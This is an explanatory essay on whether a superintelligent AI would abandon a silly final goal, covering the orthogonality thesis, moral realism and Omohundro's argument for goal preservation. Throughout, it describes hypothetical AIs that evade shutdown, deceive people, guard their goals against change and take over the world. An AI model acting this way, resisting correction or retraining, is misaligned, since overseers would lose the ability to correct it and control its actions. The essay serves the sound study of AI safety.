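# Would a superintelligent AI see that its goal is stupid and change it?

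## What is the objection, and can a final goal be stupid?

Some researchers and philosophers argue that an AI far more capable than any human could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless, such as making paperclips. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to notice that paperclips hardly matter, and would turn to something better. Replies usually rest on three ideas: the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's distinction between facts and values, Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (roughly, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal), and Steve Omohundro's argument that agents have reason to protect the goals they already have.

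The machine in the example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave an early description of it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a well-meaning team of programmers making a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It then turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention of the idea, on a mailing list. They say paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry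 none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war.

Another version uses a stamp collector. Nick Hay, a computer scientist, invented it in an article excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Nick J. Hay, M.S.* Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, retold it for the YouTube channel Computerphile in June 2015, in an episode that TheTVDB lists as *Deadly Truth of General AI?* A hobbyist connects a device to the internet and lets it run for one year. The device contains a model of the universe good enough to predict the results of any sequence of data packets it might send. It works through every possible sequence, counts the stamps at the end of each predicted year, and sends the sequence with the highest count, which fills the world with stamps.

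Hay raises the objection himself in the article: "Infecting the internet to collect stamps seems stupid", and surely the device would realise that its owner had something else in mind, or ask whether a better goal existed. He answers that readers have seen the device's complete design, and no step in it involves asking such a question. That settles the matter for Hay's device, but no physical computer could work through every possible sequence of packets. An objector may fairly wonder whether a machine that had to rely on intelligence instead of exhaustive search would also fail to question its goal.

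The strongest version of the objection rests on how much the AI would have to understand. To turn a planet into paperclips against human resistance, it would have to understand physics, economics and human psychology better than anyone alive. It could read everything people have written about what makes a life or a project worthwhile, and it would know that its own goal came from a programmer's mistake. People who understand far less give up silly ambitions all the time, so it would be strange if such an AI examined everything except its own goal.

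### Four versions of the objection

People who object in this way have at least four different complaints, and an answer to one can leave another standing.

One complaint is that the behaviour is too stupid to count as intelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom ArtsJournal quotes in *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, describes a system that chases one goal while "being oblivious to every other goal" as "artificially stupid". "Oblivious" could mean two different things here. A machine might not know that people object to becoming paperclips, which would make it a poor strategist and fairly easy to stop. Or it might know this and give it no weight, as Bostrom and Miles imagine.

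Pinker also argues that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge. He repeats the point in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He says no one would build a machine that did nothing but make paperclips, because it might wreak havoc. This argument is about what engineers would do, and it assumes that the AI gets the goal they intended. Multicore and colleagues report that Yudkowsky meant the paperclip example to illustrate the opposite case, in which people give an AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one.

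Others hold that a real intelligence chooses its own goals. Some of Miles's viewers wrote this in their comments, and the physicist David Deutsch has a more developed version of this view. As The Decoder reports in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically translating them into actions. He was discussing how anyone could recognise a general intelligence, not the paperclip example, but on this view a machine that couldn't change the goal its makers gave it would not count as a general intelligence.

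Another argument is that a better reasoner would be a better moral reasoner and would behave accordingly. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this argument "surprisingly common" and names some of its defenders. A. Kornai built on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument, in his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, that every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Others, including Waser, have proposed that certain moralities are attractors, towards which any AI will tend if it starts under mild constraints. A few of Miles's viewers went further and wrote that if a superintelligence decided that killing everyone was right, presumably it was right.

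Richard Loosemore makes the most technical complaint, which is that a clever AI would know its makers meant something else. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacks stories in which programmers try to make an AI benevolent and fail. For example, they tell it to maximise human happiness, and it puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical that people associate with pleasure. Loosemore quotes an earlier version of the complaint, which Bill Hibbard made in 2006 in reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and later tiles the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

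Loosemore's own argument starts from the fact that any advanced AI will know its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it must cut some searches short for lack of resources. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan came from such an error, disaster follows only if the AI still treats its conclusion as beyond correction, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a system that knows it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible contains a contradiction, and that a superintelligence would find it. He expects the AI to redesign itself, replacing its rigid goal statements with a large number of weak constraints that jointly determine what it does, as he thinks they do in human brains. He insists that the AI only has to be consistent for this to happen and need not share human morals.

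Yudkowsky answers, in a passage Loosemore also quotes, that an AI does not review its own code from the outside and interpret it charitably. He adds that even an extra instruction to keep the programmers satisfied with the code might be easiest to fulfil by rewiring their brains. Loosemore fairly objects to this example, since an AI that had to check its plans with people before acting would have to ask before it rewired anyone.

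But the larger argument depends on what the AI is supposed to be wrong about. If its final goal is to do what its makers intended, the programmers' protest is evidence that the plan fails, and a fallible reasoner should drop it. An AI whose final goal is a high reading on some measure of happiness can accept the protest as a true and useful fact about the programmers, but it has no bearing on the reading. That AI can admit it is fallible about every matter of fact and still carry on without contradicting itself. So the charge of inconsistency works only against machines that already aim at what people meant. Loosemore would say that a mind made of thousands of weak constraints has no single reading to maximise. That may well be true of the designs that succeed, but it is a prediction about engineering, and the contradiction does not establish it.

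### Miles's answer to the comments

Miles replied to his viewers in a 2018 video, *Intelligence and Stupidity: The Orthogonality Thesis*. He thinks their comments share one mistake, and he begins with Hume to explain it.

Hume noticed that writers on morality start with ordinary reasoning about God or human affairs, then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that Yudkowsky and others edited, quotes the passage. Hume's point, which philosophers call the is-ought gap, is that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone.

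Miles illustrates it with the weather. It is snowing, and it is cold when it snows, so it is cold outside. That reasoning is sound, and it goes from facts to another fact. "It is snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" does not follow, though it seems just as natural. You could add that it is cold, that you will get cold without a coat, and that you will freeze to death if you get cold enough, but no number of such facts is enough. The advice follows only if you add a different kind of premise, that you ought to stay alive.

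He then defines intelligence as whatever enables an agent to choose actions that achieve its goals. In practice, the agent builds an accurate model of the world, keeps it up to date, and uses it to predict what each available action would bring about. These tasks all involve questions of fact. The answers help the agent decide what to do next, but that is an "ought" question, which it also needs its goals to answer. This instrumental intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to any end.

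On this account, stupidity is always relative to something. A belief can be stupid relative to the evidence, as when someone looks out at deep snow and a snowman and concludes that it is a warm day. An action is stupid only relative to a goal. Walking into the snow without a coat is foolish for someone who hopes to sunbathe but sensible for someone who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down. People seldom mention the goal because they tend to want similar things and can take it for granted.

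A final goal, which Miles calls a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. For example, a traveller who wants to reach a distant town will want to find a railway station, but only as a way of getting there. Instrumental goals can be stupid. Looking for a pogo stick would be stupid for the traveller, though not for someone who wanted to have fun. A final goal serves no other goal, so there is nothing to judge it by, and Miles concludes that it cannot be stupid.

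Stamp collecting on a planetary scale looks idiotic, he argues, because people judge it as a means to the things they want, and it would be an idiotic way to get them. The stamp-collecting AI doesn't want those things, and by its standards human pursuits waste material because they produce so few stamps.

Some viewers had objected that nothing with so simple a goal deserves to be called intelligent. Miles accepts that they can define the word that way, but replies that a machine that gets round every attempt to switch it off, using strategies no human would have thought of, may fail somebody's definition, "but you're still dead". He prefers the technical sense because it captures the ability to get things done in the world, which is why anyone cares about advanced AI. This is a good answer to people who are reassured by a definition, as Pinker's "artificially stupid" invites them to be, but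 it doesn't yet answer people who believe that no machine could be that good at strategy without also learning to question its aims.

One objection is that a real intelligence must choose its own goals. Miles replies that it must choose its own instrumental goals, but that changing its final ones would be like willingly taking a pill that makes you want to murder your children. An agent choosing between goals also needs some standard to choose by, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Deutsch's view offers a way round this. He thinks scientists guess their theories rather than extract them from data, and then criticise and test their guesses. If motivations arise in the same way, it doesn't count against them that none follows from the facts. But criticism also has to appeal to something, and it is hard to see what an unfavourable criticism of paperclips would appeal to in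 a machine that cares only about paperclips.

Not every philosopher agrees that final goals are beyond criticism. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs and plans flawlessly, but Parfit judged the preference irrational. If Parfit was right, there is a standard for judging final goals, and Miles has put his conclusion too strongly. Bostrom (2012) discusses the case in *The Superintelligent Will* without taking a side. His argument requires only that the man could be highly intelligent in the instrumental sense, even if he is irrational, and nothing in the story rules that out.

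### The orthogonality thesis

The same paper contains the standard statement of the idea in Miles's title. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and restates this as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal means at right angles, as in a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where each point represents a possible agent.

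Bostrom adds some qualifications. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would take too much memory. For an agent to have a goal at all, the goal may need to be part of how it makes decisions, which also takes processing power. Some combinations of intelligence and motivation will not last in minds that can modify themselves. For example, such a mind might not stay intelligent for long if it had an urgent desire to be stupid.

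Armstrong is blunter and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some exceptions are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. Others are goals too unwieldy for an agent to function with, such as one that took five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to their intelligence. Making paperclips is a simple goal that does not refer to intelligence, so these exceptions do not support the objection.

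Arbital's article supports the narrower claim by asking readers to suppose that aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no particular difficulty working out what to do. They could estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield, look for better plans, and remember to eat in the meantime. A machine could carry out the same search without being paid. Armstrong lists what a sceptic has to believe about some supposedly impossible goal. The sceptic must believe that a human society with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail, and that no process of training or evolution could produce one either. The sceptic must also believe that the society would fail if it pursued the goal itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything known about human nature.

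These arguments are convincing about an agent's skill at making paperclips, but less convincing about whether it would want them. People who made paperclips for the aliens would be doing it for the money, and could still think paperclips were pointless. The objector claims that an unpaid machine could keep wanting paperclips only if it had some blind spot about how pointless they are, and that this blind spot would limit its intelligence. The Arbital article takes this objection seriously. It distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that some possible agent has the goal, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or defective in any way. It accepts that the strong form would be false if the blind spot were necessary and limited the agent's intelligence.

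Either way, the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. The thesis requires only that one suitable agent be possible, so it need not hold for every design, and it leaves open what human researchers would want to build. Armstrong expects real development teams to aim for a narrow range of the possible goals, and he takes the thesis only as a warning to them that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

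That refutes the claim that every superintelligence must abandon a silly goal, but not the claim that most would, or that the ones people are likely to build would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that people in the wider debate confuse the modest claim of possibility with the far bolder claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, and that this confusion exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

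### Following from a fact and being moved by it

The is-ought gap doesn't support everything Miles concludes from it. Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises. Whether learning certain facts will change what a mind wants depends on how that mind works, and people change in ways that no valid argument requires. Someone may visit a slaughterhouse and lose all desire to eat meat, though no description of the place entails that one ought not to eat it. Logic doesn't rule out that engineers might, on purpose or by accident, build a machine that responds to facts in a similar way. A machine might also accept every step of a sound proof that it ought to spare humanity and still not change its behavior.

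Hume also held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that some desire is necessary as well. Bostrom cites this view, not the gap, in support of the orthogonality thesis, and adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs could produce. Moral beliefs are the hardest case, because some philosophers who think there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants also think that a mind that fully grasped those truths would be moved by them.

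Miles's scheme also takes the final goal as given. It explains why an agent that judges everything by stamps will not judge stamps to be stupid, but not why the agent should still be judging by stamps next year. A goal could change through damage, retraining or slow drift without anyone finding fault with it. Bostrom remarks that people often seem content to let their own values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. The usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to differ is that an agent that cares about stamps has a motive to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing that goal. This is a claim about strategy, which the is-ought gap neither supports nor undermines.

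## Would knowing right from wrong change what it wants?

An agent with every strategic reason to protect its goal might still lose it if understanding morality were enough to change what it wants. Some philosophers think this could happen to a superintelligence. Their objection is more careful than the comments Miles was answering. They accept much of what he says about instrumental intelligence, but question whether a dangerous machine could have only that kind of intelligence.

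*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the usual case for AI risk as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which they describe as the abilities that humans have, only more of them, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

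Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, testing each meaning in turn. Suppose it means general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and act on the revision, so an intellect that greatly exceeds theirs should be able to do the same. Even someone brought up to maximise paperclips could reconsider that goal and stop.

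Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. A chess program that beats every human has no information about the world beyond the board and threatens nobody. Omohundro's imagined chess computer becomes dangerous only when it reasons about the world outside the game and works out that it can't play if someone turns it off, that more computing power would improve its play, and that killing everyone might be the safest course. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles still matter. They see no reason why a machine that can do what the general does wouldn't also ask whether winning at chess matters.

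Müller and Cannon make the same point with an imaginary Go-playing AI. Defenders of the usual argument expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But on their view, it will never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. They acknowledge that they could be wrong somewhere and that highly capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

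### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, answered Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is good enough at reaching its goals can get out of control, and being good at reaching goals includes stepping outside the chessboard. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal.

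He agrees that a superintelligence would, by definition, be able to reflect on its final goal. He leaves open how often it would do so. Except in some special bargaining situations, he expects it to change the goal rarely or never, because it would judge any proposed replacement by its current goal.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought a human can, including that promises matter or that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence will make it less likely to accept the second. So if the Go player never accepts that killing everyone is bad, this counts against its intelligence only if the claim is true. Häggström then argues that, for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone makes no difference to the number of wins,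 the claim that it has negative utility is false for that agent.

The distinction between considering and accepting answers the charge of bad logic. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis don't have to claim that the AI is unable to think certain thoughts. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but their evidence that reflection would change the goal is that people sometimes change theirs. The danger also doesn't depend on superintelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that an AI might plausibly overpower humanity by being superior in just some strategically important areas.

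Häggström's account of "negative utility" is less convincing. People who object to killing everyone don't object because of lost games of Go, and a superintelligence would know that. He also considers other readings, such as that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. He says the AI could accept either of these and reply, "Yes, but so what". But the AI might be unable to reply this way if there are moral truths that motivate any mind that understands them.

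The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not work out that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

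### The argument from moral realism

Without that assumption, the objector can argue as follows.

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated to do it (moral internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right, and so would stop making paperclips unless covering the world with them were right.

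Häggström had already discussed moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard account of what an advanced AI would want, and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". In his reply to Müller and Cannon, he calls the required combination of views the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but thinks nobody should give it a probability of zero. He also thinks it lowers the risk from AI without removing that risk.

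The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the idea more seriously. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) puts the odds of moral realism at about 85%, the odds of the orthogonality thesis near 50%, and the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%. Its main argument is that intelligence is general. A few clever people reject evolution, but Bentham's Bulldog would still expect a superintelligent AI to accept it, because it could reason well about any subject. An AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover truths like these, which are not facts about the physical world, it should be able to discover moral truths too.

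The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. An AI that got calculus wrong would build machines that failed, so whatever made it better at reaching its goals would also tend to correct its calculus. But a paperclip maximiser could make just as many paperclips without knowing right from wrong. It would have to know what people believe about morality in order to predict and deceive them, but it could learn that as psychology. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that good reasoners, including human mathematicians, don't confine themselves to questions that help them reach their other goals. That seems a fair reply about what the AI would know, but the AI would also have to act on that knowledge.

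Philosophers disagree about whether knowing right from wrong would have to change what an AI wants. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism, but 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling any motivation to do it.

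The argument requires both realism and internalism, and these figures don't show how many people hold both. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but they probably aren't. The earlier PhilPapers survey, from 2009, found a modest correlation (0.194) between moral realism and externalism. Dung also thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. So probably only a fairly small minority of specialists hold both views, though they could still be right.

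### Can a belief motivate anyone?

Realists have a reason to be wary of internalism. On the Humean theory of motivation, a belief cannot move anyone to act unless they also have a relevant desire. Two people may agree that a lake is warm enough for swimming, but only the one who wants to swim will get in. Realists generally think that moral judgements are beliefs about independent facts. If both views are right, a moral judgement cannot guarantee any motivation. Someone who wants to keep the whole argument must therefore either reject the Humean theory or say that every intelligent agent already wants to do what is right, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

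Even if Hume was wrong, a superintelligence could still have almost any final goal, according to Bostrom. Besides having a standing desire that overrides its moral beliefs, it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires, but which would still pursue any goal its makers chose.

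The overriding desire is the easiest of these to accept, because people often do things they sincerely think are wrong. Many internalists accept this and claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nobody can program desires directly into a modern AI, and that even a devoted paperclip maximiser would see that pleasure was more worthwhile once it had felt some. The first point is a reason to doubt that engineers could install a fixed desire on purpose, but training might produce one by accident. The second assumes that the machine could feel pleasure, or could work out its value without feeling it, and that this would outweigh the desire for paperclips.

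Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might never acquire the motivating beliefs is harder to assess, because on his view a superintelligence might not know the moral truths in the full sense. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how this could happen. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same example to argue the opposite. If the man were fully rational, Bentham's Bulldog argues, he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is and start to care about pain on Tuesdays. On this argument, a vastly more intelligent mind would likewise recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

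But Parfit's man already knows that the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, so he has no mistaken belief to correct. If he is irrational, he must lack some sensitivity to reasons. Using Parfit's verdict to predict what an AI would do requires the further assumption that high intelligence brings this sensitivity with it. The example can't support that assumption, because the man plans impeccably without the sensitivity.

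There isn't much to say about the alien system until somebody describes one in more detail.

### A moral expert who does not care

Dung concedes more to the moral realist than Bostrom does. He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do, and might write the best papers on ethics. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this because it is about final goals. He also grants the strong form of internalism, though many philosophers accept internalism only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither.

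He then asks what internalism implies about an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and can explain exactly why cruelty is wrong, but feels no inclination to avoid it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong. Some say she uses "wrong" only as a label for what other people call wrong, and others say she has never really mastered moral concepts.

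Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about when to describe someone as making a moral judgement, not a prediction that further study will make the professor care. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would have to say that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung does not find comforting.

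His reply reveals an ambiguity in the realist's argument, similar to the one Müller and Cannon found in the argument for AI risk. "Knowing" the moral truths could mean being able to state and apply them correctly. A superintelligence would presumably know them in this sense, but internalism does not imply that it would be moved by them. Or "knowing" could require sincere judgement as internalists understand it. Then the AI would be moved, but its intelligence would not guarantee that it knew the truths, because knowing them in this sense includes caring about them.

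A realist could still say that the professor has missed something real, like someone who has read every book about colour but never seen red. On this view, she doesn't care because she doesn't fully understand, and a mind that surpassed humans in every domain would understand. Dung thinks that internalists' explanations of the amoralist have nothing to do with her intelligence. Even if the realist is right, an AI that lacked this understanding could defeat humanity without meeting the strict definition of superintelligence. The realist would have to show that no mind could become that capable without this understanding, or at least that few would.

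### Good goals as a likely result

The philosopher Peter Railton argues for the more modest of these claims in a 2020 paper that Dung quotes. Citing evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, he suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond properly to the rest of the world may depend on each other. If they do, sensitivity to what matters ethically could be a deep feature of machines with high general intelligence, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their other abilities. Railton suggests that morality might develop by default and that a machine without it would be unusual, but he does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

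The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a similar position in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), written during a year at OpenAI. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, and could master human moral philosophy without ever using it to question that goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." He thinks that when intelligence and goals are so unrelated, someone has normally made an effort to separate them. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", because "orthogonal" would imply a right angle.

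Bentham's Bulldog opens with another remark from the same post, in which Aaronson says that people who accept the orthogonality thesis in practice "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". He believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also calls the Second World War an enormous test of the thesis, and says that most of the best scientists and philosophers opposed the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as notable exceptions.

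Armstrong had drawn the opposite lesson from the history of science. He writes that the ethics of scientists and mathematicians "have been all over the map", and his examples of evil behaviour include two Nazis, the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. Neither Armstrong nor Aaronson offers a proper sample, and many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish and hardly needed exceptional moral insight to oppose Hitler. Both are also describing human beings, most of whom have some sympathy for others. Learning what slavery was like can change a reader who already minds suffering, but its effect on a machine that had never minded suffering is less clear.

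If Railton's hypothesis is right, the machine might come to care about suffering while learning everything else. Dung answers him by distinguishing moral ability from moral motivation, but that distinction is less effective against this claim, because responding appropriately to what matters ethically may well include giving it some weight in deciding what to do. Dung says that a critic of the orthogonality thesis needs to show that having, or learning, certain abilities requires certain final goals, and Railton can be read as proposing this. Against the proposal, Dung notes that engineers can already train systems to excel at almost any reward they specify. He leaves open whether this would still hold for the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs.

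The evidence from psychopaths doesn't settle the matter either. Human children learn about the world and about right and wrong from the same people, whom they also depend on. This upbringing, rather than the nature of intelligence, might connect the two kinds of learning. Railton may still be right about machines that learn in a sufficiently human way.

Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it always ends in the same place. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of endpoints, some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then have to make sure that the AI started close enough to a good one.

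### What if morality is not on humanity's side?

A superintelligence that discovered the moral truths and acted on them might still do something most people would dread. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. They do not advocate this view, and they add that such an extinction might not harm anyone.

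Häggström takes a more specific example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which everyone should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so the AI would convert them too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the Milky Way is left for people and almost everything else becomes hedonium. Häggström points out that people could choose this compromise only if they could give the AI whatever values they liked, which would be impossible if moral truth compelled it to maximise pleasure.

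Bentham's Bulldog says that if killing everyone were objectively good, people should not try to avoid it. Dung agrees that people probably ought not to resist in that case. But most people who say that a clever machine would recognize that its goal is stupid mean that it would then leave humanity alone. Moral realism supports this only if moral truths give a superintelligence strong enough reasons to keep humans alive.

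## If it could rewrite its own goal, would it?

An advanced AI might be able to edit its own code. It would then be physically able to replace its goal of making paperclips with something better, even if moral truths did not motivate it. The usual argument that it would not do so comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented it at a conference in March 2008. The transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

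Omohundro starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. Rewriting itself is an especially important action because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it permanently, but a change to its goal would do lasting damage, as measured by its current goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted. He concludes that AIs will protect their utility functions, which score each outcome by how much the agent wants it, because "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility".

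Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. The agent will still revise its instrumental goals as it learns more. He also thinks that software might prioritize keeping its goal over surviving. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy still has the goal of making paperclips.

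*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the point with a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks. It still wants paperclips when it makes the decision, so it will choose whichever goal it expects to produce more of them, which is probably its current one. The same reasoning applies to Miles's pill, which would make a parent want to murder their children. Promising the parent that they would feel no regret afterwards wouldn't make the pill more attractive, because they care about their children, not about how satisfied they would be after murdering them.

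This argument assumes an agent that compares possible futures by its present goal. Omohundro expects powerful AIs to become such agents even if they don't start that way. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles for ever, wasting time and energy. An AI that inspected its own design would want to remove such faults, and Omohundro thinks it would end up maximising expected utility. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may have little to gain from removing them all.

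### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for agents to which it doesn't apply. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function, or the policy (its rule for selecting actions), that it will have at the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any such change at any time.

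Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds these up, multiplying each by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay, so later steps count less. A constant utility of *u* per step is therefore worth *u* + γ*u* + γ²*u* + … = *u*/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which value a rewrite differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
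- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if the rewrite would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its rewritten self will behave differently.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 0.6 per step by making paperclips. It can rewrite its goal to "everything scores 1". If it did, it would still make paperclips during the step when it made the change, but none after that.

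| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps |

The realistic agent judges outcomes only by its original goal of making paperclips, so perfect scores under a new goal have no value to it. The ignorant agent expects to keep making paperclips however it changes itself, so it might ruin itself by accident.

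Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. Theorem 14 shows that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that assigns the maximum value to everything. Theorem 15 shows that, under certain technical conditions, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself. Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function.

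The proof of Theorem 16 starts with an agent that is acting optimally and considering a new policy that would do worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility, and it would therefore not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

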